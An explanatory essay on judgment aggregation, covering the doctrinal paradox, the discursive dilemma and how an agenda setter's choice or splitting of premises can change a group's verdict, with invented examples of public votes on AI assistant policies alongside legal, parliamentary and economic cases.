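# How the choice of premises changes collective verdicts on AI behavior

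## Voting on reasons and voting on verdicts

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of answers. It began with legal scholars who asked how courts with several judges reach a decision, and it is now a branch of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Its best-known result is that each reason for a policy can win majority support even though a majority rejects the policy. When people vote on how an AI system should behave, the outcome may therefore depend on whether they vote on a rule or on the reasons for it.

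### One question, two ways to vote

Suppose someone tells an AI assistant about a miserable month and says they only want to vent, and the assistant must decide whether to suggest seeing a professional. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models should behave. Under it, Claude suggests professional help by default, but a user who just wants to vent can turn the suggestion off if there are no indicators of risk.

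Now imagine that a panel of three people, Ana, Ben and Cleo, has to decide whether to adopt such a rule. They could simply vote on it. Or they could vote on the reasons for it. After some discussion they agree that the rule stands or falls with two claims, P and Q, and they write the rule itself down as C:

- P: Users should decide for themselves whether to hear about therapy.
- Q: The assistant can reliably tell when a user is at risk.
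- C: The assistant should drop the suggestion when a user asks it to and shows no sign of risk.

All three agree that C is right if P and Q are both true, and wrong otherwise. Ana accepts both claims, so she supports the rule. Ben accepts P but doubts that software can detect risk from a few lines of text, so he opposes it. Cleo accepts Q but opposes the rule because she thinks people in distress are often wrong about what would help them.

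| | P: users should decide | Q: assistant can spot risk | C: drop the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on C, the rule loses two to one and the assistant keeps suggesting help. If the panel votes on P and Q, each passes two to one, C follows, and the assistant stops. Each member's views are consistent and stay the same across both votes.

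A proposition is a statement that each participant accepts or rejects. The conclusion, here C, is the proposition that states the verdict. The premises, P and Q, are the propositions that the group votes on to derive the conclusion. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on the conclusion alone. In the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results by logic.

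A profile is the full list of which propositions each person accepts and rejects, here the rows for Ana, Ben and Cleo together. The agenda is the set of propositions the group votes on, along with their negations. When the panel votes on the rule, its agenda is C and not C. When it votes on the reasons, its agenda is P, not P, Q and not Q. The drafter, called the "agenda setter" in the formal literature, chooses and words the propositions.

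List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, distinguish judgments from degrees of confidence. When people make a judgment in this sense, they either accept a proposition or do not, so Ben's vote against Q counts the same whether he is certain or barely leaning that way.

### Why the two votes disagree

P and Q both pass, but with different majorities. Ana and Ben accept P, and Ana and Cleo accept Q. Only Ana accepts both premises, so she is the only one who supports C.

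The same arithmetic works in larger groups. If 60 people out of 100 accept P and 60 accept Q, then at least 20 must accept both, since 60 + 60 − 100 = 20, and at most 60 can. Support for C may therefore lie anywhere from 20 to 60, and the totals for P and Q don't determine where. The two procedures agree if support for C is above 50 and give opposite verdicts if it is below 50.

When a conclusion C requires both premises P and Q, the premise-based procedure can adopt a rule that most participants reject, but it cannot reject a rule that most of them accept. If a majority accepts C, everyone in that majority accepts both P and Q, so both premises pass.

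### "And", "or", "if" and "if and only if"

The panel agrees on the rule "C if and only if P and Q". In logic, "if and only if" and "and" have fixed meanings, slightly stricter than their everyday ones.

"P and Q" is true exactly when both parts are true. "P or Q" is true exactly when at least one part is true. "C if and only if D" is true exactly when C and D are both true or both false, so anyone who accepts it must accept both C and D or reject both. The panel needs this two-way link. If its members had agreed only that the rule is right *if* P and Q hold, a vote against Q would have left the rule undecided, because there might have been some other reason to adopt it.

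An "or" produces the same problem in reverse. Suppose the panel had agreed to keep the suggestion if and only if users should not decide for themselves or the assistant cannot reliably spot risk. Only Cleo accepts the claim about users, and only Ben accepts the claim about the assistant. Both claims fail by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure rejects keeping the suggestion, even though Ben and Cleo both want to keep it. As List and Pettit point out, an "or" case is an "and" case with the propositions negated. With "or", therefore, the premise-based procedure can differ from the majority verdict only by rejecting what most participants accept.

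In standard logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a person who rejects P counts as accepting "if P then Q", whatever they think of Q. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) gives an example with an "if" as a premise. A cabinet of three ministers considers whether current carbon dioxide emissions lead to global warming, whether the government should cut emissions if they do, and whether it should cut emissions. One minister accepts all three. Another accepts that emissions cause warming but denies that the government should cut them if so, and opposes cuts. The third accepts the "if" but denies the warming, and also opposes cuts. Two ministers accept the warming and two accept the "if", but only one accepts the cuts that follow from them.

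### From appeal courts to a general problem

The modern discussion started with two American law professors, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In the closing pages of *Unpacking the Court* (1986), an article about how judges decide together, they imagined a criminal appeal before three judges. The defendant wants the conviction overturned on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury, and either ground would be enough. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes issue by issue, each ground fails two to one and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges would have overturned it if they had decided alone.

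Textbooks repeat their later example, about a broken contract. A court must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract and the third accepts only the breach, the same pattern as Ana, Ben and Cleo. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) called the conflict between the two ways of counting the "doctrinal paradox", after the legal doctrine that tells judges which issues decide a case. They thought neither way was always better, and suggested that when the two conflict, the judges should discuss the matter and hold a "metavote" on which to use.

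Later authors usually credit the paradox to the 1986 article. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, objects that it does not appear there. He traces the name to a paper that Kornhauser published alone in 1992 and the contract example to 1993. He may well be right about the name and the example, but the criminal appeal in the 1986 article already has the structure, and Kornhauser and Sager called its outcome "paradoxical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* credits the mathematician Poisson with a similar observation in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca with another in 1921.

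In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) extended the problem beyond the courts. In his example, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. Again, two of three accept each premise but only one accepts the sacrifice. Pettit noted that ordinary meetings use both procedures. In some, people discuss a proposal and then vote on it. In others, a chairperson calls for a show of hands on each consideration and announces what follows. He preferred the name "discursive dilemma" because the problem can arise without legal doctrine, in any group that wants to judge on the basis of reasons, and because it is more a hard choice than a strict paradox. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, agreed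 that it can arise in any group of three or more people whose decision divides into at least two smaller ones, but added that in most cases the choice of procedure makes no difference.

Many authors now treat the two names as synonyms. Mongin insists on a distinction, and it is a useful one. The doctrinal paradox is a clash between two procedures: vote on the premises and get one verdict, vote on the conclusion and get the other. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction inside a single set of collective judgments. To see it, add the panel's agreed link to the agenda and let the panel vote on everything. Majorities then accept four propositions:

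- P
- Q
- C if and only if P and Q
- not C

These cannot all be true, although any three of them can. The premise-based procedure removes the contradiction by ignoring the vote on C. Pettit observed that a group could instead keep its verdict on C and overturn its vote on one of the premises.

Seeing the problem as a contradiction made it possible to ask whether some cleverer method of voting would avoid it. List and Pettit answered with a theorem about aggregation rules, meaning methods that turn a profile into one collective set of judgments. Take any agenda that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and their negations. No aggregation rule for that agenda can meet four conditions at once:

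1. It works for every profile in which each participant answers every question without self-contradiction.
2. It always returns collective answers that are complete and free of contradiction.
3. It gives every participant the same weight.
4. It treats every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of individual votes always produces the same collective answer, whichever proposition the votes are about.

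Majority voting on each proposition violates the second condition, as the panel's table shows. The premise-based procedure violates the fourth, since two votes out of three are enough to reject a premise but not the conclusion. The problem about three judges grew into a field of mathematics because of List and Pettit's result, which was the first of many such theorems.

### Where the premises come from

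Judges in a contract case take their premises from contract law, which defines validity and breach as the issues and specifies how the two together determine liability. But Kornhauser and Sager remarked in 1986 that identifying the issues in an appeal requires someone to break the idea of a fair trial into simpler components.

No body of law specifies the premises for deciding when an assistant should suggest therapy. Ana, Ben and Cleo voted on a claim about users' choices and a claim about the assistant's skill, but a different drafter might have asked them whether unwanted advice drives people away and whether those people end up worse off. Some alternative agendas are equivalent, meaning they pose the same decision in different terms. In a public input process, where members of the public help decide how an AI system should behave, someone has to set the agenda before anyone can vote on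 premises. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) considers the possibility that a person in charge of the agenda could upset a collective judgment by adding or withdrawing propositions. The three-person table takes P and Q as given, so it doesn't show what happens to the verdict when someone chooses them.

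## Equivalent sets of premises that give different verdicts

Suppose a company asks the public whether its AI assistant may write satire about politicians. The country has two large parties, L and R, and the drafter has three propositions to choose from:

- A: The assistant may write satire about politicians of party L.
- B: The assistant may write satire about politicians of party R.
- E: The assistant must treat the two parties alike.

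E is true exactly when A and B have the same answer, that is, when the assistant may mock both parties or neither.

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Of 1,000 people, 340 would allow satire of both party L and party R, 330 would allow satire of L only, and 330 would allow satire of R only. Nobody wants to rule out both.

### Three agendas, three policies

| Camp | People | A: satire of L | B: satire of R | E: treat alike |
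|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties | 340 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L only | 330 | Yes | No | No |
| R only | 330 | No | Yes | No |
| Total yes | | 670 | 670 | 340 |
| Total no | | 330 | 330 | 660 |

The answers to any two of these propositions determine the answer to the third, so the drafter needs to put only two to the vote and can choose any pair.

| Premises | Votes | What follows | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
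| A and B | A passes 670 to 330, B passes 670 to 330 | E is true | Satire of both |
| A and E | A passes 670 to 330, E fails 340 to 660 | B is false | Satire of L only |
| B and E | B passes 670 to 330, E fails 340 to 660 | A is false | Satire of R only |

In the middle row, the group has decided that the assistant may mock L and that it need not treat the parties alike. Since E is false exactly when A and B have different answers, B must be false, and the assistant has to refuse to satirize R. Yet no one has changed their mind, and 670 of the 1,000 people think it may write such satire.

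The verdicts differ because the majority judgments contradict each other, as they did on the therapy panel. Majorities accept A, accept B and reject E. Any two of these judgments can hold together, but all three cannot. The answer on whichever proposition the drafter leaves out is derived from the other two, and it is the opposite of what the majority thinks. The group therefore overrules 660 people if the drafter leaves out E, and 670 if the drafter leaves out A or B.

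No other pair of yes-or-no questions can single out one policy from the four possible ones (both, L only, R only and neither). Each question would have to divide the policies two against two, and the only three ways to do that are A, B and E.

As long as nobody wants to rule out both, the three agendas give three different policies whenever each camp is smaller than half, so the camps don't have to be nearly equal. Suppose the camp for satire of both grows to 498 and the other two shrink to 251 each. A and B now pass by 749 to 251, but E still fails by 498 to 502, so everything in the second table still follows. E passes only when that camp reaches 501, and then all three agendas allow satire of both.

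The count assumes that people answer E by comparing their own answers to A and B, which may be optimistic. "Treat the two parties alike" sounds fair, so someone who would allow satire of only one party might still hesitate to vote against it. If 161 of the 660 opponents voted for E, it would pass by 501 to 499, and the two agendas that include it would lead to satire of both parties.

### Bonn, Berlin and the same city

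The satire example copies its structure from Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, who began with a real debate. In 1991, after reunification, Germany's parliament considered whether parliament and government should move from Bonn to Berlin. Cariani and his co-authors imagined a committee of three people with these views:

| | Parliament should be in | Government should be in | Both should move |
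|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Berlin | Berlin | Yes |
| Member 2 | Berlin | Bonn | No |
| Member 3 | Bonn | Berlin | No |
| Majority | Berlin | Berlin | No |

If the committee votes on the first two columns and derives the third, both institutions move. If it votes on the third column directly, they don't. Then the authors replaced the second premise. One of the real motions concerned whether parliament and government should stay together, so they let the committee vote on that instead:

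| | Parliament should be in | Both should be in the same city | Both should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Berlin | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Berlin | No | No |
| Member 3 | Bonn | No | No |
| Majority | Berlin | No | No |

Member 3 wants the government in Berlin and parliament in Bonn, and so rejects both premises. The premise-based procedure now rejects the proposal to move both, as the direct vote does, and Cariani and colleagues conclude that "the paradox has vanished".

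The second set of premises resolves the clash over whether parliament and the government should share a city, but it also decides where the government goes. If parliament moves and the two should not share a city, the government stays in Bonn. Members 1 and 3 want it in Berlin, so the derived answer now clashes with the majority on a different proposition. Cariani and colleagues list a third possible set, the government's move and the shared city. With those premises, the committee would send the government to Berlin and keep parliament in Bonn, although members 1 and 2 want parliament to move. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to treat "same city" as less basic than the other two propositions, though whether some set of premises is still the right one is a separate question.

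The three sets pose the same decision only if each institution will be in either Bonn or Berlin, an assumption stated in a footnote of the paper. Otherwise, parliament might move to Dresden while the government stayed in Bonn, so that neither was in Berlin but they still didn't share a city. The satire example needs a similar assumption. Someone who would allow gentle jokes about L and savage ones about R accepts both A and B, but can reasonably deny that the assistant treats the parties alike. E can replace A or B only if "alike" means nothing more than the same yes or no for both parties.

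The real parliament voted on five motions, not three bare propositions, and members approved the order of the votes before the debate opened, according to the Bundestag's official record, *Plenarprotokoll 12/34* (1991). They first rejected a compromise that would have separated parliament from government, by 489 votes to 147 according to *Dokumente zur „Hauptstadt-Debatte“*, a collection of the texts by the German monthly *Blätter*. In the final vote, Berlin beat Bonn by 338 to 320. But the Berlin motion was itself a package that kept most of the government jobs in Bonn, so these totals don't show how the members would have answered the committee's questions one at a time.

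### The same effect with numbers

The effect also occurs with numerical estimates. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the product of the other two quantities, and each expert's forecasts are consistent with this. For each quantity, the panel can adopt the median (middle) estimate.

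| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

If the panel settles output per worker and the number of workers and multiplies them, it forecasts a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If it settles GDP directly, it forecasts 2,900 billion. Dividing that GDP by the number of workers gives about 111,500 euros per worker, but the median estimate was 106,000. Averages are inconsistent too. The average estimates of output per worker and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion. Dietrich and List use the table to show that sensible methods can produce inconsistent collective estimates. It is an equally good example of agenda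 choice, because any two of the three quantities determine the third, just as with A, B and E.

### What an agenda settles

In *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2006), the economist Franz Dietrich defines the scope of an agenda, a concept that helps in comparing such cases. The scope is the set of propositions that every complete and consistent set of answers to the agenda settles as true or false. A proposition that some sets of answers settle and others leave open is outside the scope.

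If the agenda consists of A, B and their negations, a group that has answered A and B has also answered E, "A and B", "A or B" and everything else it can build from the two. All of these are in the scope, but a proposition about satire of judges is not, because no answer about the two parties bears on it.

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, calls two agendas equivalent if they have the same scope. We can test this by checking whether each agenda settles everything on the other. A and B together settle E. A and E together settle B, because B has the same answer as A if E is true and the opposite answer if E is false. The two agendas are therefore equivalent, and the same check shows that the agenda of B and E is equivalent to them.

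Agenda manipulation means changing the agenda to change a collective judgment while individual opinions stay the same. In a 2006 paper, Dietrich calls it "logical" when the old and new agendas have the same scope. In the satire example, logical manipulation can produce any of the three policies that anyone supports, even though the drafter only restates the problem and the new agenda still settles every question the old one would have. Dietrich concedes that these limits might make logical manipulation look mild.

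Replacing B by E is one of several changes that preserve the scope. A drafter can also add a proposition that the others already settle, such as "A and B". In the satire vote, that proposition would get 340 votes and fail, even though A and B both pass. Or the drafter can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each complete policy. Those questions would get 340 votes for both, 330 for L only, 330 for R only and 0 for neither, so all four would fail and the group would have rejected every possible policy. These last two changes produce contradictions, but replacing B by E produces a consistent verdict, which makes the replacement harder to notice. Dietrich also studied which voting rules resist such changes.

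Other changes to the premises alter the scope. The new agenda may settle more or less than the old one and still always settle the conclusion, or it may settle the conclusion only with some voting results.

### Votes at different depths of one argument

Reasons often rest on further reasons, and a drafter can ask about either. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, show that the premise-based procedure can give different results at different levels of the same argument. Their conclusion has the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". These letters do not refer to satire.

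To give them some content, imagine a panel that must decide whether an assistant should summarize a leaked document. The panel agrees that it should do so if and only if two conditions hold. The document must be either already widely available (A) or of strong public interest (B), and it must either contain nothing private (C) or have the consent of the people it names (D). Bovens and Rabinowicz specify only which propositions win majorities. The following three voters fit their description:

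| | A | B | C | D | A or B | C or D | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the four detailed propositions, each fails by two votes to one. The first condition then fails because A and B are both false, and the second fails because C and D are both false, so the assistant refuses. If the panel votes on the two conditions themselves, each passes by two votes to one, and the assistant writes the summary.

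In this example, the detailed vote agrees with the panel's direct vote on the conclusion, but only because of how these three voters happened to vote. Suppose instead that voter 2 accepts B and D, and voter 3 accepts none of the four. Each detailed proposition still gets one vote and fails, and each condition still gets two and passes. But voters 1 and 2 now both want the summary, so the detailed vote goes against the majority. Neither voting on the detailed propositions nor voting on the conditions reliably brings the result closer to what most participants conclude.

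These two agendas are not equivalent. Answers to A and B settle "A or B", but a yes to "A or B" does not settle which of the two is true, so the detailed agenda has the larger scope. Both agendas are certain to settle the conclusion. Ana, Ben and Cleo faced the same sort of choice in the therapy case. Given their agreed link, answers to P and Q settle C, but an answer to C alone need not settle P or Q, so a direct vote on the rule is the shallowest vote available.

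Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure "unstable" for this reason and contrast it with the conclusion-based procedure, which allows voting at only one level. They leave open how serious the problem is.

### Premises that may leave the question open

Dietrich's 2016 paper opens with a central bank chair who wants his board to declare that prices will rise, but knows that a majority disagrees. So he replaces "prices will rise" on the agenda with two other propositions, "GDP will grow" and "if GDP grows, then prices will rise".

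| | GDP will grow | If GDP grows, prices will rise | Prices will rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both new propositions pass, and together they imply that prices will rise. Member 2 counts as accepting the conditional because they deny that GDP will grow.

The chair took a risk, however, because the board could have rejected growth and accepted the "if". Nothing would then have followed about prices, which might or might not rise in an economy that isn't growing. The only question on the old agenda was whether prices will rise, and the new agenda doesn't cover it.

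How much that risk matters depends on what happens when a group reaches no answer. Dietrich suggests that the chair may want higher interest rates, which the bank will adopt only if the board concludes there is a risk of inflation. In that case, reaching no answer has the same effect as a "no". The chair was going to lose the direct vote anyway, so he loses nothing by trying the other agenda. A chair who needed a definite answer either way would have more reason to hesitate.

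### From "if" to "if and only if"

A drafter can remove the risk by changing the connective, as Dietrich showed in his 2006 paper. In its example, a cabinet split into three equal camps considers whether the country can afford a budget deficit and whether it should raise spending on education. The last two columns link these questions, first with "if" and then with "if and only if".

| | Can afford a deficit | Should raise spending | If it can afford a deficit, it should raise spending | It should raise spending if and only if it can afford a deficit |
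|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camp 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Camp 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first three columns have the same pattern as List and Puppe's emissions cabinet example. Dietrich and List use this pattern again for a panel that asks whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain concentration by 2050 and whether the Arctic Ocean will then be free of ice.

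Suppose the original agenda asks about the deficit and about education spending. The cabinet says yes to the first and no to the second, so spending stays where it is. A drafter who favors more spending replaces the second question with the "if" statement. The cabinet accepts both propositions on the new agenda, and spending goes up. But the drafter runs the same risk as the bank's chair, because the cabinet would have decided nothing about education spending if it had rejected the deficit proposition and accepted the "if" statement. Dietrich points out that an agenda setter may not have the power to propose an agenda that could leave the original question unanswered.

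The "if and only if" version gets around that restriction. Here is what each combination of answers implies about spending:

| Can afford a deficit | Linking statement | Result with "if" | Result with "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Raise spending | Raise spending |
| Yes | No | Do not raise it | Do not raise it |
| No | Yes | Open | Do not raise it |
| No | No | Contradiction | Raise spending |

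With "if", one consistent combination does not settle the spending question, so that question lies outside the scope. The last row is impossible, since rejecting the "if" means accepting that the country can afford a deficit. With "if and only if", all four combinations are possible, and each corresponds to exactly one pair of answers to the original two questions. The new agenda therefore has the same scope as the original, and the swap counts as "logical" manipulation. Each camp gives the same answer to the "if and only if" as to the "if", so the cabinet still votes for the increase.

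The same change would have had a slightly different effect at the central bank. With "prices will rise if and only if GDP grows" as a premise, the chair would have been certain to get an answer about inflation and would still have won the vote. But the old agenda covered only inflation, while the new one would also have settled growth, so the two would not have been equivalent, and the board would have voted at a deeper level.

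In both cases the swap works because participants judge the "if and only if" by the rules of logic. Camp 1 counts as accepting it because its ministers accept both parts. But some of them might want to spend more on education whether or not the country can afford a deficit, and they would probably vote against the sentence on reading it. If all of camp 1 did so, the "if and only if" would fail by two camps to one. The cabinet would then have accepted that the country can afford a deficit but rejected the "if and only if", which under the table above means no increase in spending.

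## How far a drafter can move the result by splitting a question

In the satire example, about a third of the public already supported each policy that a drafter could reach. A drafter who splits a question can get a policy adopted with far less support than that. The drafter looks for two claims that the policy depends on, each doubted by different people, and puts those claims to a vote instead of the policy itself.

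### Passing a policy that one person in five supports

Suppose a company offers an AI tutor to teenagers and asks the public whether parents should be able to read the conversations. Participants agree that parents should have access if and only if two claims hold:

- X: Parents are entitled to know what their teenage children discuss with an AI system.
- Y: Teenagers would go on using the tutor openly if they knew their parents could read along.
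- C: Parents should be able to read the conversations.

The shares below are invented.

| Group | Share | X | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both claims | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept only X | 35% | Yes | No | No |
| Accept only Y | 35% | No | Yes | No |
| Accept neither | 10% | No | No | No |
| Total yes | | 55% | 55% | 20% |

A direct vote rejects parental access by 80% to 20%. If the participants vote on X and Y separately, both pass with 55% and parents get access. This happens because the opponents disagree about what is wrong with the policy. Those who object only because they think teenagers would stop talking openly still vote for X, and those who object only because they think parents shouldn't read the conversations still vote for Y.

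In general, let c be the share who accept both claims, a the share who accept only X, b the share who accept only Y, and d the share who accept neither. X gets c + a and Y gets c + b, so both pass when

c + a > ½ and c + b > ½.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2c + a + b > 1. Since a + b + c + d = 1, c must be greater than d. The split can therefore work only if more people accept both claims than accept neither. Those who accept only one claim must also be divided evenly enough between the two, with a between ½ − c and ½ − d. In the tutor example, that range is 30% to 40%.

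If nobody rejects both claims, the policy can pass with any share of supporters c above zero. Suppose that out of 1,001 people, one accepts both claims, 500 accept only X and 500 accept only Y. Each claim passes by 501 votes to 500, so the group adopts a policy that only one person supports. At least one supporter is necessary, because without any, the shares who accept only X and only Y, a and b, would both have to exceed one half, which is impossible.

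### Defeating a policy that nine people in ten support

A drafter can defeat a policy that most participants support by splitting the case for it into claims joined by "or" and putting each claim to a separate majority vote. Suppose a company is considering whether to hold back a voice-cloning feature, and participants agree that it should do so if and only if the feature would cause a wave of fraud or put voice actors out of work. If 45% accept only the claim about fraud, 45% accept only the claim about actors, and 10% accept neither, then 90% want the company to hold the feature back. But each claim gets only 45% and fails, so the company releases the feature.

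This is the tutor example with every answer reversed, so for the defeat to occur, more people must reject both claims than accept both. A small increase in the number who accept both can therefore undo it. Suppose that 12% accept both claims, 39% accept only the first, 39% accept only the second, and 10% still accept neither. Each claim now gets 51% and passes. People who worry about fraud may well worry about jobs too, so a drafter has to find reasons that few people hold together.

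### Premises built from logic alone

X and Y are real considerations about parents and teenagers. A drafter can also split C with the help of any other proposition R, because C is logically equivalent to

(C or R) and (C or not R).

If C is true, both parts are true. If C is false, one part must be false, since R and "not R" cannot both be true.

Supporters of C accept both parts, whatever they think of R. An opponent of C accepts "C or R" if they accept R, and "C or not R" if they reject R. If c is the share of all voters who support C, and r is the share who oppose C but accept R, then "C or R" gets c + r. "C or not R" gets 1 − r, because everyone except those opponents accepts it. Both parts get a majority when r is between ½ − c and ½. With 20% support for C, r must be between 30% and 50% of all voters, or between 37.5% and 62.5% of the opponents.

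R can be any claim that divides the opponents fairly evenly, even an irrelevant one such as "the seaside is better than the mountains". Voters would notice the trick if a ballot asked them to accept "parents should be able to read the conversations, or the seaside is better than the mountains". But a relevant R can produce sentences that could appear in an ordinary questionnaire. If R is "heavy use of AI tutors harms learning", then in standard logic "C or not R" amounts to "if heavy use harms learning, parents should have access", and "C or R" to "if heavy use does no harm, parents should have access". The calculation still assumes that an opponent who thinks heavy use is harmless accepts the sentence about harm. Most real opponents would probably reject both sentences, and both would then fail.

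A drafter who wants to defeat C can replace it with "(C and R) or (C and not R)", which is also equivalent to C. If C has 90% support, both parts fail when between 40% and 50% of all voters accept C and R together.

The parts of these formulas are logically connected, so some combinations of answers are impossible. Anyone who rejects "C or R" rejects both C and R, and must therefore accept "C or not R". Nobody can consistently reject both parts, so d is zero and any positive c can be enough. X and Y, by contrast, are logically independent. A person can believe that parents are entitled to know and still hold either view about how teenagers would react, and 10% of the participants reject both claims without contradicting themselves. Splitting therefore also works with ordinary premises, which are the ones to worry about.

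### More premises

Adding premises widens the gap between voting on each premise and voting directly on the conclusion, C. Suppose C requires k premises, each with support p, and people's views on the premises are statistically independent, so that knowing someone's view on one doesn't help predict their view on another. This differs from logical independence, which concerns the combinations of views people could consistently hold. In separate majority votes, all the premises pass if p > ½, however many there are. But only a share pᵏ of people accept all of them, so a direct vote on C passes only if pᵏ > ½, which requires p > 2^(−1/k). List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, derived the same threshold for voters who try to judge whether each premise is true.

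| Number of premises | Support each premise needs for C to win a direct vote | Support for C if each premise has 60% | Support for C if each premise has 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 79% | 22% | 51% |
| 5 | 87% | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 93% | 0.6% | 11% |

With five premises at 80% each, every one passes by a landslide and two thirds of the voters oppose the result.

People's opinions on different premises are rarely independent. If people who trust the company accept every favorable claim and everyone else rejects them all, support for C is as high as support for the premises, and splitting the question has no effect. But people who accept one premise may also be less likely to accept another. In the tutor example, support for parental access would have been about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) if opinions on the premises had been independent, but it was only 20%. A drafter can therefore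 move the result most by choosing premises that appeal to opposing groups.

### Which way a split tilts the vote

A drafter who wants a "yes" can split a question into premises joined by "and" without losing a vote that the policy would otherwise have won. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, proved this for any number of premises and any voting rule under which an extra "yes" never hurts a proposition, provided the group uses the same rule for the premises and the conclusion. The proof extends the argument for two premises and a simple majority. Splitting with "or" favors a "no" instead.

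Miyashita also proved a converse, that under majority voting only a pure "and" guarantees that the premises pass whenever the conclusion would. Suppose the company should offer a new feature if and only if it is at least two of safe, useful and fair. One voter accepts "safe" and "useful", another accepts "safe" and "fair", and the third accepts nothing. Two of the three want the feature, but only "safe" wins a majority, so it fails the premise vote. Suppose instead that one voter accepts all three claims, another only "safe" and the third only "useful". Two of the three oppose the feature, but "safe" and "useful" both pass, so the company offers it. The drafter therefore has to know something about the voters before deciding whether to split such a question.

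In a footnote, Miyashita applies the result to agenda setters. Someone who cannot change the voting rule may still have an "unambiguously better agenda", one that can only improve the chances of the outcome they want. Any conclusion C can be written in either an "and" form or an "or" form, so the drafter can logically choose which way to push the outcome.

The choice to split a question can have an honest motive. Miyashita (2017), in *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises*, an earlier version of the article, compared the mistakes each procedure tends to make. On "and" questions, voting on the premises protects better against a wrong "no" but makes a wrong "yes" more likely. A group that would rather occasionally adopt a bad rule than miss a good one therefore has reason to split the question, whatever result its drafter wants.

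### A unanimous "no" that becomes a "yes"

A policy that depends on two premises needs at least one supporter to pass, but one that depends on three can pass with none. The economist Klaus Nehring built a theory around the three-premise case. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (2005), he imagined three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires that the defendant had a duty to take care, behaved negligently and thereby caused the harm.

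| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges finds a different element missing. Each element therefore passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on each element separately awards damages that none of its members would award.

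This violates the Pareto principle, which holds that a group should not choose an outcome when every member prefers the same alternative. Nehring is much less troubled by the ordinary conflict between premises and conclusion. He argues that a group that takes reasons into account will naturally sometimes decide differently from one that doesn't, but overruling every member is harder to justify.

The drafter of the tutor question could produce the same pattern by adding a third claim, that the company can store the conversations securely. If a different third of the public rejects each claim, all three pass with 67% and parents get access, even though nobody thinks they should have it.

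### Requiring more than a majority for each premise

Nehring shows that, for "and" questions with K premises, the group can avoid this problem by accepting a premise only if its support exceeds 1 − 1/K. For three premises, that means more than two thirds. If all three premises meet this threshold, fewer than a third of the voters reject each one. Those who reject at least one premise therefore make up less than the whole electorate, so at least one voter must accept all three.

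That guarantees only one supporter. To guarantee a majority for the policy, the people who reject at least one premise must make up less than half of the voters. By the same count, this is ensured if each premise is rejected by less than 1/(2K) of the voters.

| Number of premises | Support per premise that guarantees one supporter of the policy | Support per premise that guarantees a majority for the policy |
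|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 50% | Above 75% |
| 3 | Above 67% | Above 83% |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above 90% |
| 10 | Above 90% | Above 95% |

In the tutor example, X and Y each had 55% support, which meets the weaker bar and is far below the stricter one. But high bars can also block popular policies. With five premises and a bar of 80%, a policy that 79% of people support will fail if all its opponents reject the same premise.

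The remedy also depends on whether the connective is "and" or "or". To protect a unanimous "yes" on an "or" question, the group has to lower the quota for each premise, to about a third when there are three. A two-thirds requirement would make the problem worse. Nehring shows that one set of quotas can protect unanimity under both connectives only when there are two premises. A single supermajority rule for every question therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the drafter can still choose the connective.

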